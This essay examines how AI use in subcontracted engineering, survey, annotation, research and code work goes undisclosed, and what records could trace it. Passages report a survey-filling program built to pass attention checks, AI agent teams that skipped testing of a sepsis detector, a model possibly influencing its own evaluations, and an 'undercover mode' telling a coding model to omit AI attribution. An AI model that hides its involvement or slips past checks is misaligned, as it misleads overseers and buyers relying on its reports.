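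A model's review of its own code can still be useful. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had two models draft and review solutions to 116 programming problems without running the code. The share of correct solutions rose from 71.6% to 84.5% when GPT-5.5 reviewed its own drafts, and to 89.7% when Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed them instead. But when Claude reviewed its own drafts, it repaired three solutions and broke three others, so the share stayed at 91.4%.

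*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a small experiment with 150 planted errors. One review by the model that wrote the material and one by a different model together caught 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two reviews by the original model. Two reviews by the strongest outside model did about as well as the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.

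A reviewer who knew that a model had already checked the spreadsheet could spend the time on a different kind of check, such as recalculating the strengths from the raw logs or looking at the soil samples. A different kind of check is less likely to miss the same flaws. The consultancy's reviewer had no reason to choose one, because the files arrived without any record that a model had already checked them.

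### What safety engineering already requires

Safety engineers have rules about who may check a piece of work and which tools they may trust to do it. Most of these rules predate language models and work only if someone knows that the tool was used.

DO-178C is the main standard for airborne software, and its companion DO-330 covers tool qualification, the evidence that a tool works reliably. A developer must qualify a tool if it replaces or automates a required activity and nobody verifies its output. The strictest of five levels applies to tools that could insert an error into the most critical software. A model that writes a subcontractor's code needs no qualification if people then review and test the code as DO-178C requires. The model does need qualification if the subcontractor's engineers also use it to do the review, but if they sign that review as their own, the prime contractor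 would have no reason to ask whether the model was qualified.

DO-178C also requires independent verification for many of its objectives, and generally defines this as checking by someone other than the developer. Under IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, an independent person may assess the least critical systems, but an independent organisation must assess the most critical. Two organisations can satisfy this rule and still use the same AI model. The standard does address this kind of shared weakness in hardware, where engineers estimate what fraction of failures will affect all the duplicate parts at once.

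American nuclear plants follow Appendix B of the federal regulation 10 CFR 50, which requires someone other than the original designer to verify a design, though the two may work for the same organisation. A plant's owner may delegate quality assurance to contractors but stays responsible for it. The owner must also have ways of controlling purchased services, and could choose to include a question about AI use.

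Engineers in the United States who seal a document face a stricter test. State laws vary, but they generally require the engineer to have directly controlled and personally supervised the work, a standard called "responsible charge". Reading and stamping a finished report is usually not enough, though there are limited exceptions for taking over another engineer's work. An engineer who doesn't know that a model classified the soil can hardly have supervised the classification, even if they supervised the analyst.

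### Regulators and developers use the tools too

Idaho National Laboratory's *Evaluation of AI Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (2026) reports that experts judged an AI-generated chapter of a nuclear safety analysis to be an acceptable technical first draft. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing*, the US Department of Energy plans a tool for recording and resolving discrepancies in such drafts. It is also seeking a formal working group with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors.

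The NRC's own reviewers are also starting to use AI. Basia Sall, the commission's chief data officer, credits the technology with shortening its reviews (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). NRC slides describe an assistant for staff who assess requests to raise a reactor's power, a review that covers about 120 technical areas. NRC (2026) also lists tests of ChatGPT Enterprise and Google Gemini for drafting and summarising non-sensitive material. If an applicant's drafting tool and the regulator's assistant run on the same model, the review may miss some of the same problems as the draft. To check for this, both sides would have to record which model they used.

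Britain had not settled its position by early December 2026. Salisbury CND's *AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025), a campaign group's summary of a trade press report, says the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) was considering "AI-enhanced drafting" of safety assessments as part of a review of its assessment principles. 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* gives December 2026 as the expected date for the final principles. ONR worked through four examples of AI with people from ten organisations, but states that the findings are not a formal regulatory position (ONR, 2026). The Nuclear Institute's strategy for the industry lists guidance on using generative AI to support safety cases as still to be written.

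AI developers have the same difficulty with their own safety documents. A system card is a developer's published account of what a model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic disclosed that its staff had used the model to debug the software used to evaluate it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged the risk that a misaligned model could influence the tests meant to measure it, but didn't consider the risk serious. Readers who disagree know which results to question because Anthropic disclosed how it used the model.

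### The case for ignoring where work came from

Many engineers would say that undisclosed AI use shouldn't matter, because an embankment will hold or fail regardless of who calculated the soil strength. People make mistakes too, and nobody asks analysts to disclose that they slept badly. A competent person who has to answer for the work already has good reason to check it properly. Labeling AI contributions may even weaken that incentive by giving the signer something else to blame.

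In *Lacey*, Wilner held the receiving lawyers responsible too, although nobody had told them about the AI. Some software projects take a similar view. In *To Ban or not to Ban?*, Yang, He and Zhou (2026) studied how 67 prominent open-source projects handle AI contributions. They call one group "quality-first" because its projects apply their existing standards for quality and ease of review instead of writing special rules for AI.

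Labels can also bias the review. The loss of trust that Schilke and Reimann measured could lead a reviewer to reject good work. Excessive strictness is a real problem. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed hardware designs. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty designs, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones. Once nearly all work contains some AI contribution, a reviewer will learn almost nothing from a label that reads only "AI used".

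These arguments are good, and probably right where checking is strong. If a proof-checking program has accepted a mathematical proof, it makes little difference who wrote it. The same goes for a function so small that a test can cover every possible input. A partial remedy for the bias problem is to keep the AI record in the file but show it to the first reviewer only after they have written down their findings. The reviewer can then decide whether the work needs a different kind of check.

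### When checking is weaker than making

Most checks on code and safety documents are much weaker than a proof checker. All 27 of Knight and Leveson's programs had passed 200 tests, and 21 of them later failed. In Nogueira and colleagues' experiment, about a third of the programs that passed three basic tests failed a later one. A hazard analysis can't be run and tested like these programs, so its reviewer has to notice any hazard the author left out.

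A weak checker can do harm. In Xiang and colleagues' experiment, when GPT-5.5 reviewed the stronger drafts by Claude Opus 4.7, it repaired three solutions and broke thirteen, and the share of correct solutions fell from 91.4% to 82.8%. The reviewers couldn't run the code, a limit that programmers don't normally face but readers of safety reports do.

The volume of work can also weaken checking. Yang and colleagues describe a 19,000-line change to the software project Node.js, which a member of its technical committee had generated with Claude Code. More than 80 developers signed a petition to ban AI-assisted contributions. The committee member was competent and could answer for the change, but someone else still had to read 19,000 lines. The submitter's competence helps only to the extent that the submitter or someone else has checked the code.

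### A signer who cannot see the work

The argument for a single accountable signer also assumes that the signer can find out what went wrong. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar problem in teams of AI agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. In one experiment, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases, but the cost limit was too low to allow it, so the agents had to choose between safety and money.

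Each model did the job about 30 times as a single agent and about 30 times as a team, with a project manager and eight coders who each built a part. With the most capable model, Mythos Preview, the share of sepsis cases caught was on average 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents'. With Claude Opus 4.7, the gap was 36 points. Agents in teams tested the finished program less often, and when they noticed it was missing patients, they fixed it less often. These differences accounted for most of the gap, which Srinivasan and colleagues attribute to diffusion of responsibility, with each agent keeping to its own part and leaving the whole program to others.

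Adding reviewers didn't reliably help, whether the coders reviewed each other, each had a dedicated reviewer, or the manager reviewed everything. Telling every coder it was personally responsible for safety didn't reliably help either. The most reliable remedy was to make one coder responsible for the whole program's safety, with permission to change any file, and to give everyone a written safety specification.

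Unlike the AI agents in the study, firms have contracts, insurers and reputations, which might make them more careful overall or only more careful about their own part. All the agents were Claude models, and another Claude model classified their behaviour, so the classifier may share the agents' blind spots. The effect also varied. When the agents built a news recommender, the gap for Mythos Preview was only three points, and diffusion of responsibility explained the results less clearly.

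If the finding carries over, it partly supports the opposing view, since one clearly responsible party did better than many who shared the responsibility. But the safety lead in the experiment could open and change every file. The consultancy in the embankment example is responsible but lacks that access. It can't test the analyst's classification because it received one table and four conclusions and doesn't know the analyst exists.

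### Finding everything a faulty model touched

A signature also doesn't help much when a fault affects many pieces of work at once. Carmakers can recall every car that contains a defective airbag because they know which part went into which car. American nuclear rules require similar tracking of physical parts, so that nobody installs one known to be defective.

Suppose a provider announces in November that one version of its model, available from February to April, sometimes confused two units of soil strength. The specialist firm has delivered 80 reports this year, six of which used that version, and each report takes twelve hours to recheck. If the firm recorded which model was used for each report, it can recheck only those six, in 72 hours. Without records, it must spend 960 hours rechecking all 80 or ask its freelancers what they remember using in March. A researcher who learns that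 some of the people paid to label data had a model do it has the same problem.

The person who signed each report remains responsible for it, but that doesn't help anyone work out which six to open. A thorough review at the time might not have prevented the problem either, because a reviewer in March couldn't have known about a fault that the provider found in November.

Liu and colleagues have shown that such a search is possible in code. They looked for marks that AI tools leave in a project's history, such as commit trailers and the tools' email addresses, and followed each problem from the change that introduced it to the latest version. A firm could use the same method to find code from a faulty model, but if the trailers name only the tool and not the model version, the search would return everything written with that tool. It would also miss any change that was never tagged or whose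 tag someone had removed, as some Linux kernel maintainers do.

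## Research data and human judgements bought through contractors

If a language model had put every borehole in the right soil class, the council would have got what it paid for. But suppose the council also pays for a survey of 500 of the people living behind the embankment, to find out whether they would put up with two years of building work. A model could write 500 well-argued answers in minutes, but they would be useless to the council because they wouldn't show what the residents think.

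AI developers buy a great deal of data on human judgements. One of their main methods for shaping a model's behaviour is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which paid annotators compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give more of the kind they prefer. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the method is thought to suit intuitions that are easy to express but hard to turn into rules. If an annotator asks a chatbot which answer is better, the developer pays for a human preference but gets a chatbot's output, which it could have generated itself.

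Some labels depend much less on opinion. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes building a large preference dataset, reports that language models were more efficient and reliable than human annotators on maths and coding questions. A buyer who unknowingly receives AI-made labels for such questions may have overpaid, but the labels can still be right.

### From an AI laboratory to a worker

Suppose an AI laboratory hires a data vendor to collect 50,000 comparisons of answers to health questions. The vendor writes the instructions and promises a certain quality. It finds annotators through a staffing platform, which pays a worker 40p per comparison. The worker pastes both answers into a chatbot and clicks on the one it recommends. The platform sends the vendor a table of worker IDs, choices and times. The vendor merges this with other tables and delivers a file in which every row is labelled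 "human preference".

A university's chain is often shorter, with a panel company between the researcher and the respondents, but undisclosed AI use can occur there too. The buyer also has less to examine than the council did, because an annotator delivers a click rather than something like the embankment analyst's eleven pages, which an engineer could read critically.

The person completing a task may not be the person the platform recruited. Litman, a researcher quoted in the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold worker identification numbers for Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. Each sale adds a link to the chain without the data buyer's knowledge.

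### From summaries to whole surveys

The first widely cited estimate of AI use by crowd workers came from a study of MTurk workers. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, repeated an older experiment in which workers summarised research abstracts. They used keystroke records and a program that classifies text as human or synthetic to estimate that 33% to 46% of the workers had used a language model. They warned that the result might not hold for tasks less suited to language models.

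A follow-up, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), tested ways to stop crowd workers from using these models. According to Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, banning copy and paste or showing the text as an image lowered the estimated rate of use but didn't eliminate it.

In those experiments, a person still took the job and used a model for part of it. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built a program that completes the whole survey. It reads each page, passes the questions to a language model and enters the answers. The model bases its answers on an invented person's age, income, education and home state, and on a record of its earlier answers. The program also imitates human reading times and mouse movements, and makes occasional typing mistakes.

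The program used o4-mini, a model that newer ones have long since surpassed, and passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. When one question asked humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time. It also adjusted its answers to the education level of the person it was playing. It named 95.5% of American state capitals correctly as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who hadn't finished high school.

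Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than staying on a managed panel. Platforms such as Prolific, which recruits paid participants for research, track each account's identity, devices and behaviour over many studies. Rothschild and colleagues also note that Westwood withheld the program's code, so nobody else can test it. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it. Their distinction is still useful, because Westwood showed that a program can pass the checks, but not how often anyone uses one.

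### What the 2026 measurements found

Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study of how often chatbots answer online surveys. The researchers bought responses from 13 companies and ran them through Prolific's detection tool. It flagged about 16% of the 400 responses from MTurk, but fewer than 1% of the roughly 4,800 from the other 12 companies. The flagged responses were poor, whereas chatbots that the researchers ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Andrew Gordon, the lead author, therefore suspects that old-fashioned scripts, not chatbots, produced the flagged responses.

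Westwood declined an invitation to work on the study and told Retraction Watch that Prolific had a financial stake in the result and hadn't let outsiders examine its tool. In a trial, the tool had identified all 125 surveys completed by AI and cleared all 124 completed by people. The trial used only five AI systems, though, and anyone who makes money from fake responses has a strong incentive to build one that the tool misses.

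In the summer of 2025, Xu and Malkin surveyed 250 people about privacy and drones and looked for those who got help from a chatbot. They recorded what participants copied and pasted, and flagged anyone who admitted using AI, who copied survey text and pasted in text from outside, or who pasted something for every open question. They could not confirm that the people they flagged had used a model. On MTurk, about 41% of participants in the basic version of the survey also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some of them were working together.

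Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence so far in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, because they could see workers' conversations with ChatGPT. They matched the donated chat histories of 408 Prolific workers who used ChatGPT at least weekly to 712,930 submissions made between December 2022 and February 2026. They then used a model to classify whether ChatGPT had contributed to an answer, and compared a sample of the classifications with human judgements.

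| Source | Platform | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues | MTurk | Using a model to write a summary | 33–46% of workers |
| Xu and Malkin | MTurk | Suspicious pasting or an admission | 83.7% of respondents |
| Xu and Malkin | Prolific | Suspicious pasting or an admission | 8% of respondents |
| Prolific's study, in Retraction Watch | MTurk | Software apparently completing the survey | About 16% of responses |
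| Prolific's study, in Retraction Watch | 12 other companies | Software apparently completing the survey | Under 1% of responses |
| Sehgal and colleagues | Prolific | ChatGPT contributing to an answer | 1% of submissions |

Much of the disagreement comes from counting different things. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but they had made about 1,750 submissions each, so they had many chances to do so. 21 of the 408 workers made 64% of the assisted submissions, and without them the overall rate of assisted submissions would have been 0.4%.

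Sehgal and colleagues also surveyed 2,500 Prolific workers, most of whom they hadn't observed. About 11% of those asked directly said they had used AI on a study. An indirect method, in which people report only how many statements on a list are true of them, gave 14%. About 63% of the people surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of those had used it on a study, as in the observed group, at least 43% of all the workers surveyed would have done so. The two groups may differ, and people may forget one exchange among hundreds of studies, but a buyer who relies on asking workers is likely to miss most of those who have ever used AI on a study.

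The 1% could be too low, since three-quarters of the observed workers also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers couldn't see those conversations. It could also be too high for Prolific as a whole, because the researchers chose regular ChatGPT users. Prolific is also one of the better research platforms, so a vendor whose annotators compare chatbot answers all day, at a fixed rate per comparison, could have a very different figure.

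Researchers approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions for payment, nearly the same share as for the others. They also approved all 60 of the assisted submissions that had a payment decision and came from studies whose instructions explicitly banned AI. In more than half of the assisted submissions, workers used AI to answer a question about their own attitudes, preferences or judgements, where a chatbot's answer can't replace the worker's.

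### What AI answers do to the data

AI answers tend to make real effects harder to detect in an experiment. Suppose a leaflet about flooding raises people's support for the embankment by 0.40 standard deviations, but 10% of the answers come from chatbots that never saw the leaflet. The measured effect falls to 0.9 × 0.40, or 0.36. Sehgal and colleagues cite a simulation that produced the same figure for 10% assistance. The researcher would need about 23% more participants to detect the smaller effect as reliably. If only 1% of the answers came from chatbots, the measured effect would fall only slightly, to 0.396.

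In preference data, AI answers can reverse the result. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two answers, while the chatbot that some annotators use picks the longer one 90% of the time. If a share *a* of the labels comes from the chatbot, the share of labels that favour the shorter answer is

0.6(1 − a) + 0.1a = 0.6 − 0.5a.

At *a* = 20% the labels are evenly split, and at 30% only 45% favour the shorter answer. Developers commonly use such labels to train a reward model, then train the main model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. In the usual formula, the gap between two answers' scores is ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the share of labels favouring the first. The shorter answer's score minus the longer answer's is +0.41 with human labels alone and −0.20 at *a* = 30%. The developer then trains its model to write longer answers than most people want, and its records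 list that preference as human.

*Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that different language models showed strong biases when labelling preferences, so the direction of the error would depend on which chatbot the annotators used. A laboratory could end up tuning its model towards a competitor's preferences. The size of the error would depend on the share of labels that came from the chatbot. If that share were 1%, 59.5% of all labels would still favour the shorter answer.

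Human labels have problems too. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that people often answer labelling questions without holding any real opinion. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from RLHF data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. They weren't studying AI use, but the result shows how much can depend on whose answers the buyer keeps. Their filter might also favour workers who use AI, since someone who gives every item to the same model could look very consistent.

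Buyers often judge quality by how often annotators agree. Suppose two people working without a chatbot agree on 70% of items, a person and a chatbot also agree on 70%, and two workers using the same chatbot agree on 95%. If half the workers use it, a quarter of all pairs consist of two chatbot users, and average agreement rises to 76%. If 80% use it, agreement reaches 86%. The vendor's quality therefore appears to improve as less of its data comes from people. If the vendor also drops annotators who often disagree with the majority, it will start to lose those who do the work themselves.

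Xu and Malkin found signs of this sameness in real answers. They compared answers within each group on a standard measure of similarity in meaning, and the suspected AI answers scored 0.54 while the rest scored 0.35. When asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of the 46 suspected AI users named a scientist, often Alan Turing or Leonardo da Vinci, compared with only one of the other 153 respondents.

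The same substitution can spoil an evaluation. If a laboratory pays people to compare its new model with a rival's, and they ask a chatbot to do it, the laboratory gets a third model's comparison instead of human judgements. Because models tend to share errors, agreement among these raters is weak evidence that they are right.

AI-made annotations are less of a problem when the dataset's makers disclose them. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026) found in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* that, in the datasets they examined, models now generate most of the written explanations of why a piece of code is unsafe. Researchers who know this can check the explanations or leave them out, but they wouldn't know to do so if a vendor had sold them the explanations as the work of security experts.

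### What countermeasures cost honest workers

The cheapest measure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, they flagged none of 50 respondents for AI use, compared with 8% when they didn't ask. The difference is only four people, so it could easily be chance.

Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of MTurk respondents may still have used a model even when copy and paste was blocked. The block also had side effects, with 29.4% of respondents giving poor answers, such as "yes" to a question that asked for an explanation. About 14% of the responses had no keystroke data, perhaps because the respondents had switched off the survey's tracking code. People who like to write in a separate document could not paste in their answers, and in the other versions of the survey they might have looked like chatbot users.

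Some companies check identities instead. Verasight's *Solving the “existential threat of large language models to online survey research”* (2025) describes requiring a verified phone, a match in public records and a consistent location. These checks make it harder to run hundreds of fake accounts or to sell an account, but they may exclude real people who have recently moved or who appear in few public records. They can't show whether a verified person asked a chatbot for the answer.

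Prolific offers a tool for detecting AI assistance, but according to Sehgal and colleagues it screens only open-ended questions, and about half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or exact answers. They recommend judging workers on their record across many studies, since a few people account for most of the AI use. That also seems fairer than rejecting individual answers. If 100 of 10,000 submissions were AI-assisted, a check that caught them all and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would accuse 99 honest workers.

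Workers who are wrongly rejected lose the payment and can also be shut out of later work. Xu and Malkin, for instance, accepted only workers with an approval rate above 98%. Someone with 100 submissions and two wrongful rejections would have been ineligible for their survey.

### Who signs a mathematics paper

Research papers have authors, so readers at least know whom to ask. Mathematicians have had to decide quickly what authorship means, because AI systems now produce some of their field's main results. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), which the International Mathematical Union has endorsed and more than 2,600 people have signed, asks authors to include a section on the tools they used. It reserves credit for humans and makes the human authors solely responsible for correctness and citations.

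AI companies have adopted their own authorship practices. OpenAI's paper on the unit distance problem, a question about points in a plane, lists only "OpenAI" as its author. *Authorship in the AI Age* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI defended this, saying that the whole company had contributed and that naming the people at the end of the process would be unfair to the rest. *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author.

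Most publishers wouldn't accept Claude as an author. They follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which holds that an AI tool can't be an author because it can't take responsibility for the work. A company can take responsibility, but readers can't learn from its name who checked the proof. A company would also seem to fail the Association for Computing Machinery's rule, quoted in Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, that every author must be an identifiable human being.

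Human authors can also sign a paper and credit the model in the text. Scientific American describes two teams that submitted papers on the same day proving the same result in quantum cryptography. Both credited OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra with the core ideas. Without those statements, readers might have thought the two teams had found the same argument independently, and trusted it more for that reason.

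### Disclosure rules and actual use

Quanta reports that by late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions. For *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) read all 152 new papers in two fields over five days in September. Fifty-three reported using AI for the mathematics and eight for language, typesetting or figures, together 40%. Six reported using no AI, and 85 did not mention AI use.

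Those 85 papers may or may not have involved AI. For each of the 152 papers, De Bie wrote to the authors and asked them to state whether they had used it. Several promised to add a statement, while some refused on principle to name the model they had used. Springer has told the editors of De Bie's journal that it will require AI statements with all new submissions by the end of 2026.

An AI disclosure statement can be short and still useful. Kretschmer (2026) argues in *On AI Disclosures* that journals should require detailed statements, and opens with an example. The example names the model, lists four tasks it did, such as finding legal precedents and helping with the bibliography, and states that a human wrote all the text.

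Researchers who have measured both AI use and its disclosure have found a wide gap between them. Li, Chase and colleagues (2026), in *Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software*, found that 715 of 917 survey respondents (78%) used AI for their quantum computing work. In the typical quantum software project they examined, only 0.57% of code changes carried a line crediting an AI tool. The first figure counts people, while the second counts changes and omits disclosures written in ordinary prose, so the real gap is smaller than these figures suggest. Even so, someone reading those projects' histories would badly underestimate how many contributors use AI.

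### When a contractor wrote the draft

Journals ask authors whether they used AI, but the authors may not have written the paper. Suppose a drug company hires a contract research firm to run a trial, and the firm hires a freelance medical writer to draft the article. The writer uses a model to write the discussion section, then edits it. Three doctors read the draft, suggest changes and sign as authors. On the journal's form, they truthfully answer that they did not use AI.

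Many articles name the medical writer in the acknowledgements, partly because of older scandals over ghostwriting, but without listing the writer's tools. The doctors are still responsible for the discussion section, like the lawyers who received the outline in *Lacey*.

A form for disclosing any use of AI on the manuscript, including by people the authors hadn't hired themselves, would at least prompt the doctors to ask the research firm, and the firm to ask the writer. If the trial also included an online patient survey, the doctors would need to ask the panel company separately who answered it, because a statement about the drafting of the article wouldn't cover that.

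## AI labels in code repositories

The doctors who signed the drug-trial article could learn about the model only by asking, because an article doesn't record how each sentence got there. Software projects usually keep this kind of record for their code. Most programmers store their work in Git, a program that keeps a project's history as a series of commits. Each commit is a set of changes with a name, a date and a message, and the message can include a label that mentions AI. Projects can keep their history for decades, so a label added today could still be there when someone finds a fault.

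### What a commit records

Suppose the specialist firm keeps the embankment analyst's script in a repository, which is a project folder together with its Git history. The analyst, here called Dana Reed, corrects the abbreviation that the model misread, and the engineer, Sam Okoro, accepts the correction. The commit might look like this:

```
Author:    Dana Reed <dana@reed.example>
Committer: Sam Okoro <sam@ground.example>

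Read "SC" as sandy clay in the second crew's logs

The script had put boreholes 58 to 60 in the wrong class.

Assisted-by: Claude:claude-opus-5-5
Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>
Signed-off-by: Dana Reed <dana@reed.example>
Signed-off-by: Sam Okoro <sam@ground.example>
```

Git fills in the first two lines from the settings on each person's computer. The author is whoever made the change, and the committer is whoever put it into this copy of the history. Even if a model wrote all the new code and Reed only pressed a key, Git would still name Reed as the author.

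The last four lines are commit trailers. "Co-authored-by" credits a second author, whom the hosting service GitHub displays beside the first. Some AI tools, such as Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, add this line by default, while others add nothing. The Linux kernel project introduced "Assisted-by" to label AI help. A person types it or tells the tool to add it.

"Signed-off-by" is older, and a person is supposed to add it deliberately. It refers to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text that the Linux project adopted in 2004, after the company SCO claimed that the kernel contained its code. Someone who adds the line certifies that they wrote the contribution and may submit it under the project's licence, that it builds on earlier work whose licence allows this, or that they are passing on, unchanged, a contribution someone else certified. They also accept that the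 project will keep a public record of the contribution indefinitely.

The Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO) is unusual in being designed for work that passes through several hands. Each person who forwards a change adds a sign-off line below the previous one, so a reader can follow the handovers in order. But the certificate covers the right to submit the code, and a person could sign it without having read the code closely. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* guidance therefore allows only humans to sign off, and requires them to review all AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. The sign-off line looks the same whether or not they reviewed the code. It is also ordinary text that anyone can type in anyone's name, unlike a cryptographic signature.

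### How the labels disappear

A trailer is part of a commit's message, so it is lost whenever someone rewrites the message or leaves it behind.

Suppose Reed makes twelve small commits while repairing the script, three of them with AI labels. Many teams combine these into a single commit when they accept the work, which is called a squash merge. Someone then writes one message for the combined commit or accepts the one the hosting service suggests. Depending on the settings, the suggested message may be only a title, without the labels. If the three labels are kept, they apply to all twelve changes, and a later reader can't tell which ones involved the model.

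Rebasing moves a series of commits to a new starting point by recreating them one at a time. It normally keeps the commit messages, though the programmer can edit them. Each recreated commit gets a new identifier. If a firm lists AI-assisted commits in a separate spreadsheet, the entries for the rebased commits will refer to identifiers no longer in the project's history.

Copying does the most damage in contract work. A supplier often delivers its code as a folder or compressed archive with no commit history. The consultancy adds it to its own repository in a single commit with a message like "Import supplier code, September", which lists whoever did the import as the author. The labels still exist in the supplier's repository, but the consultancy may not have access to it. A client could ask for the full history, but a supplier may hesitate to share its abandoned attempts and its staff's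 remarks about them.

Labels that survive can also be hard to find. Programmers trace the origin of a line of code with the command "git blame", which shows the last commit that changed it. If an automatic formatter has since changed the line, the command shows the formatting commit. The AI label is in an earlier commit, which a hurried reader may not check.

A coding tool might not add an AI label at all. Claude Code's users can turn off its co-author line, and an employer can turn it off for all its staff.

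### Counting the traces

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched for the remaining traces of AI tools in World of Code, a research archive that covers more than 180 million repositories. They sorted these traces into four types. The examples below come from their December 2024 snapshot.

| Trace | Example | What the search found |
|---|---|---|
| The tool has its own account | OpenHands | 7,972 commits |
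| The tool puts a phrase in the commit message | Replit | 385,668 commits |
| Developers' names have the tool's name added | Aider | 25,215 commits by 355 developers |
| The project contains only a settings file for the tool | GitHub Copilot | 92,276 projects, with traces in under 0.5% of commits |

A settings file shows that someone set up the project for an AI tool, but not whether anyone used the tool or which code it wrote.

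In the October 2025 snapshot, a search for commits under Claude Code's own account, the method most studies of AI adoption rely on, found 28,154. Adding a search of commit messages for the tool's co-author line and a similar phrase raised the total to 850,157, of which the account search had found 3.3%.

Most of that thirtyfold gap exists because Claude Code usually commits under the developer's own name and mentions itself only in the commit message. The two searches had 21,971 commits in common, so searching the messages alone would have found about 99% of the total. Nearly everything this census shows about Claude Code's commits therefore depends on lines in the messages that a user can turn off.

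Even 850,157 is a lower bound, because it leaves out developers who had turned the line off, those who pasted code from a chat window, and commits whose labels vanished in a squash merge. Khosravani and Mockus checked 495 search results by hand, which shows how often a marked commit really involved the tool, but nobody knows how many unmarked commits did. In their April 2026 snapshot, 63.6% of the 21,078 projects with settings files for Claude also had commits that visibly involved it. In the remaining 7,700 or so, either nobody used the tool after setting it up or its use left no mark that the search could find.

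The answer also depends on where researchers look. Many projects accept changes through pull requests, which are proposals that people can discuss on a hosting service before the code is added. Khosravani and Mockus compared their results with a separate census of pull requests. That census missed 79% of the Claude Code adopters they found through commits, while their own commit search missed essentially everyone who used Codex, OpenAI's tool. If a client compared two suppliers by counting AI labels, any difference might only reflect which tools the suppliers had bought.

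The census covers public repositories, but most subcontracted code is private. Companies may enforce labels better than volunteers do, or may switch them off more often, and public data can't show which. The archive also grew between snapshots, so part of the apparent growth in AI use comes from wider coverage.

The same gap affects research on the quality of AI-written code. Liu and colleagues, for example, could study only changes marked as AI-assisted. If programmers who leave the label on are more careful, unmarked AI code may have more problems than the marked code in the study.

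### Projects that forbid the label

Some projects instruct AI tools not to credit themselves in the commit history. Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, examined 22,854 popular and active GitHub repositories in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had a file of instructions for AI tools to read before starting work. Among repositories whose instructions included rules on commit messages, 7.5% prohibited AI attribution and about half as many (59 repositories) required it. For pull requests, more repositories required disclosure (5.8%) than prohibited it (1.9%).

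A project can sensibly require disclosure of AI help in pull requests while keeping AI labels out of commit messages. A reviewer can use the information immediately, but commit messages are part of the permanent history, where some maintainers want only human authors. According to a message on the Linux kernel's mailing list that quotes the news site LWN, Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many computers, requires contributors to disclose AI help but forbids them to list AI as a co-author or to add an "Assisted-by" line.

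Under such a rule, the reviewer is well informed but a company that later copies the repository is not, because the hosting service stores the pull request discussion outside the Git history. A copy of the code and all its commits doesn't include that discussion.

Zarzycki's percentages are uncertain because a language model sorted the instructions, and the attribution figures come from a smaller model's uncorrected labels. When Zarzycki coded 60 statements by hand, the models assigned the same subject area only 43–50% of the time. The sample also leaves out small and inactive projects. The files show what tools were told to do, but the tools may not have followed those instructions. Most of the instructions (74%) gave no reason. Some projects may want to hide AI use, while others may just find the extra attribution line untidy.

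Most of the repositories with commit-message rules didn't mention attribution, so it depends on each tool's default setting. Policies written for people address it more often. About half of those that Hora and Robbes found required disclosure, but they sampled GitHub's most popular repositories, which are also unlike a typical subcontractor's. Contributors don't necessarily follow a policy, either. Li and colleagues found that very few changes in the quantum software projects they examined credited an AI tool.

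### Undercover mode

A tool's maker can also decide that its own staff should leave no label. In March 2026 the source code of Claude Code leaked, and programmers who read it found a feature called "undercover mode", meant for Anthropic employees working on public repositories. It instructed the model to keep internal information, such as the code names of unreleased models, out of commit messages, and to omit the co-author line and any mention of being an AI.

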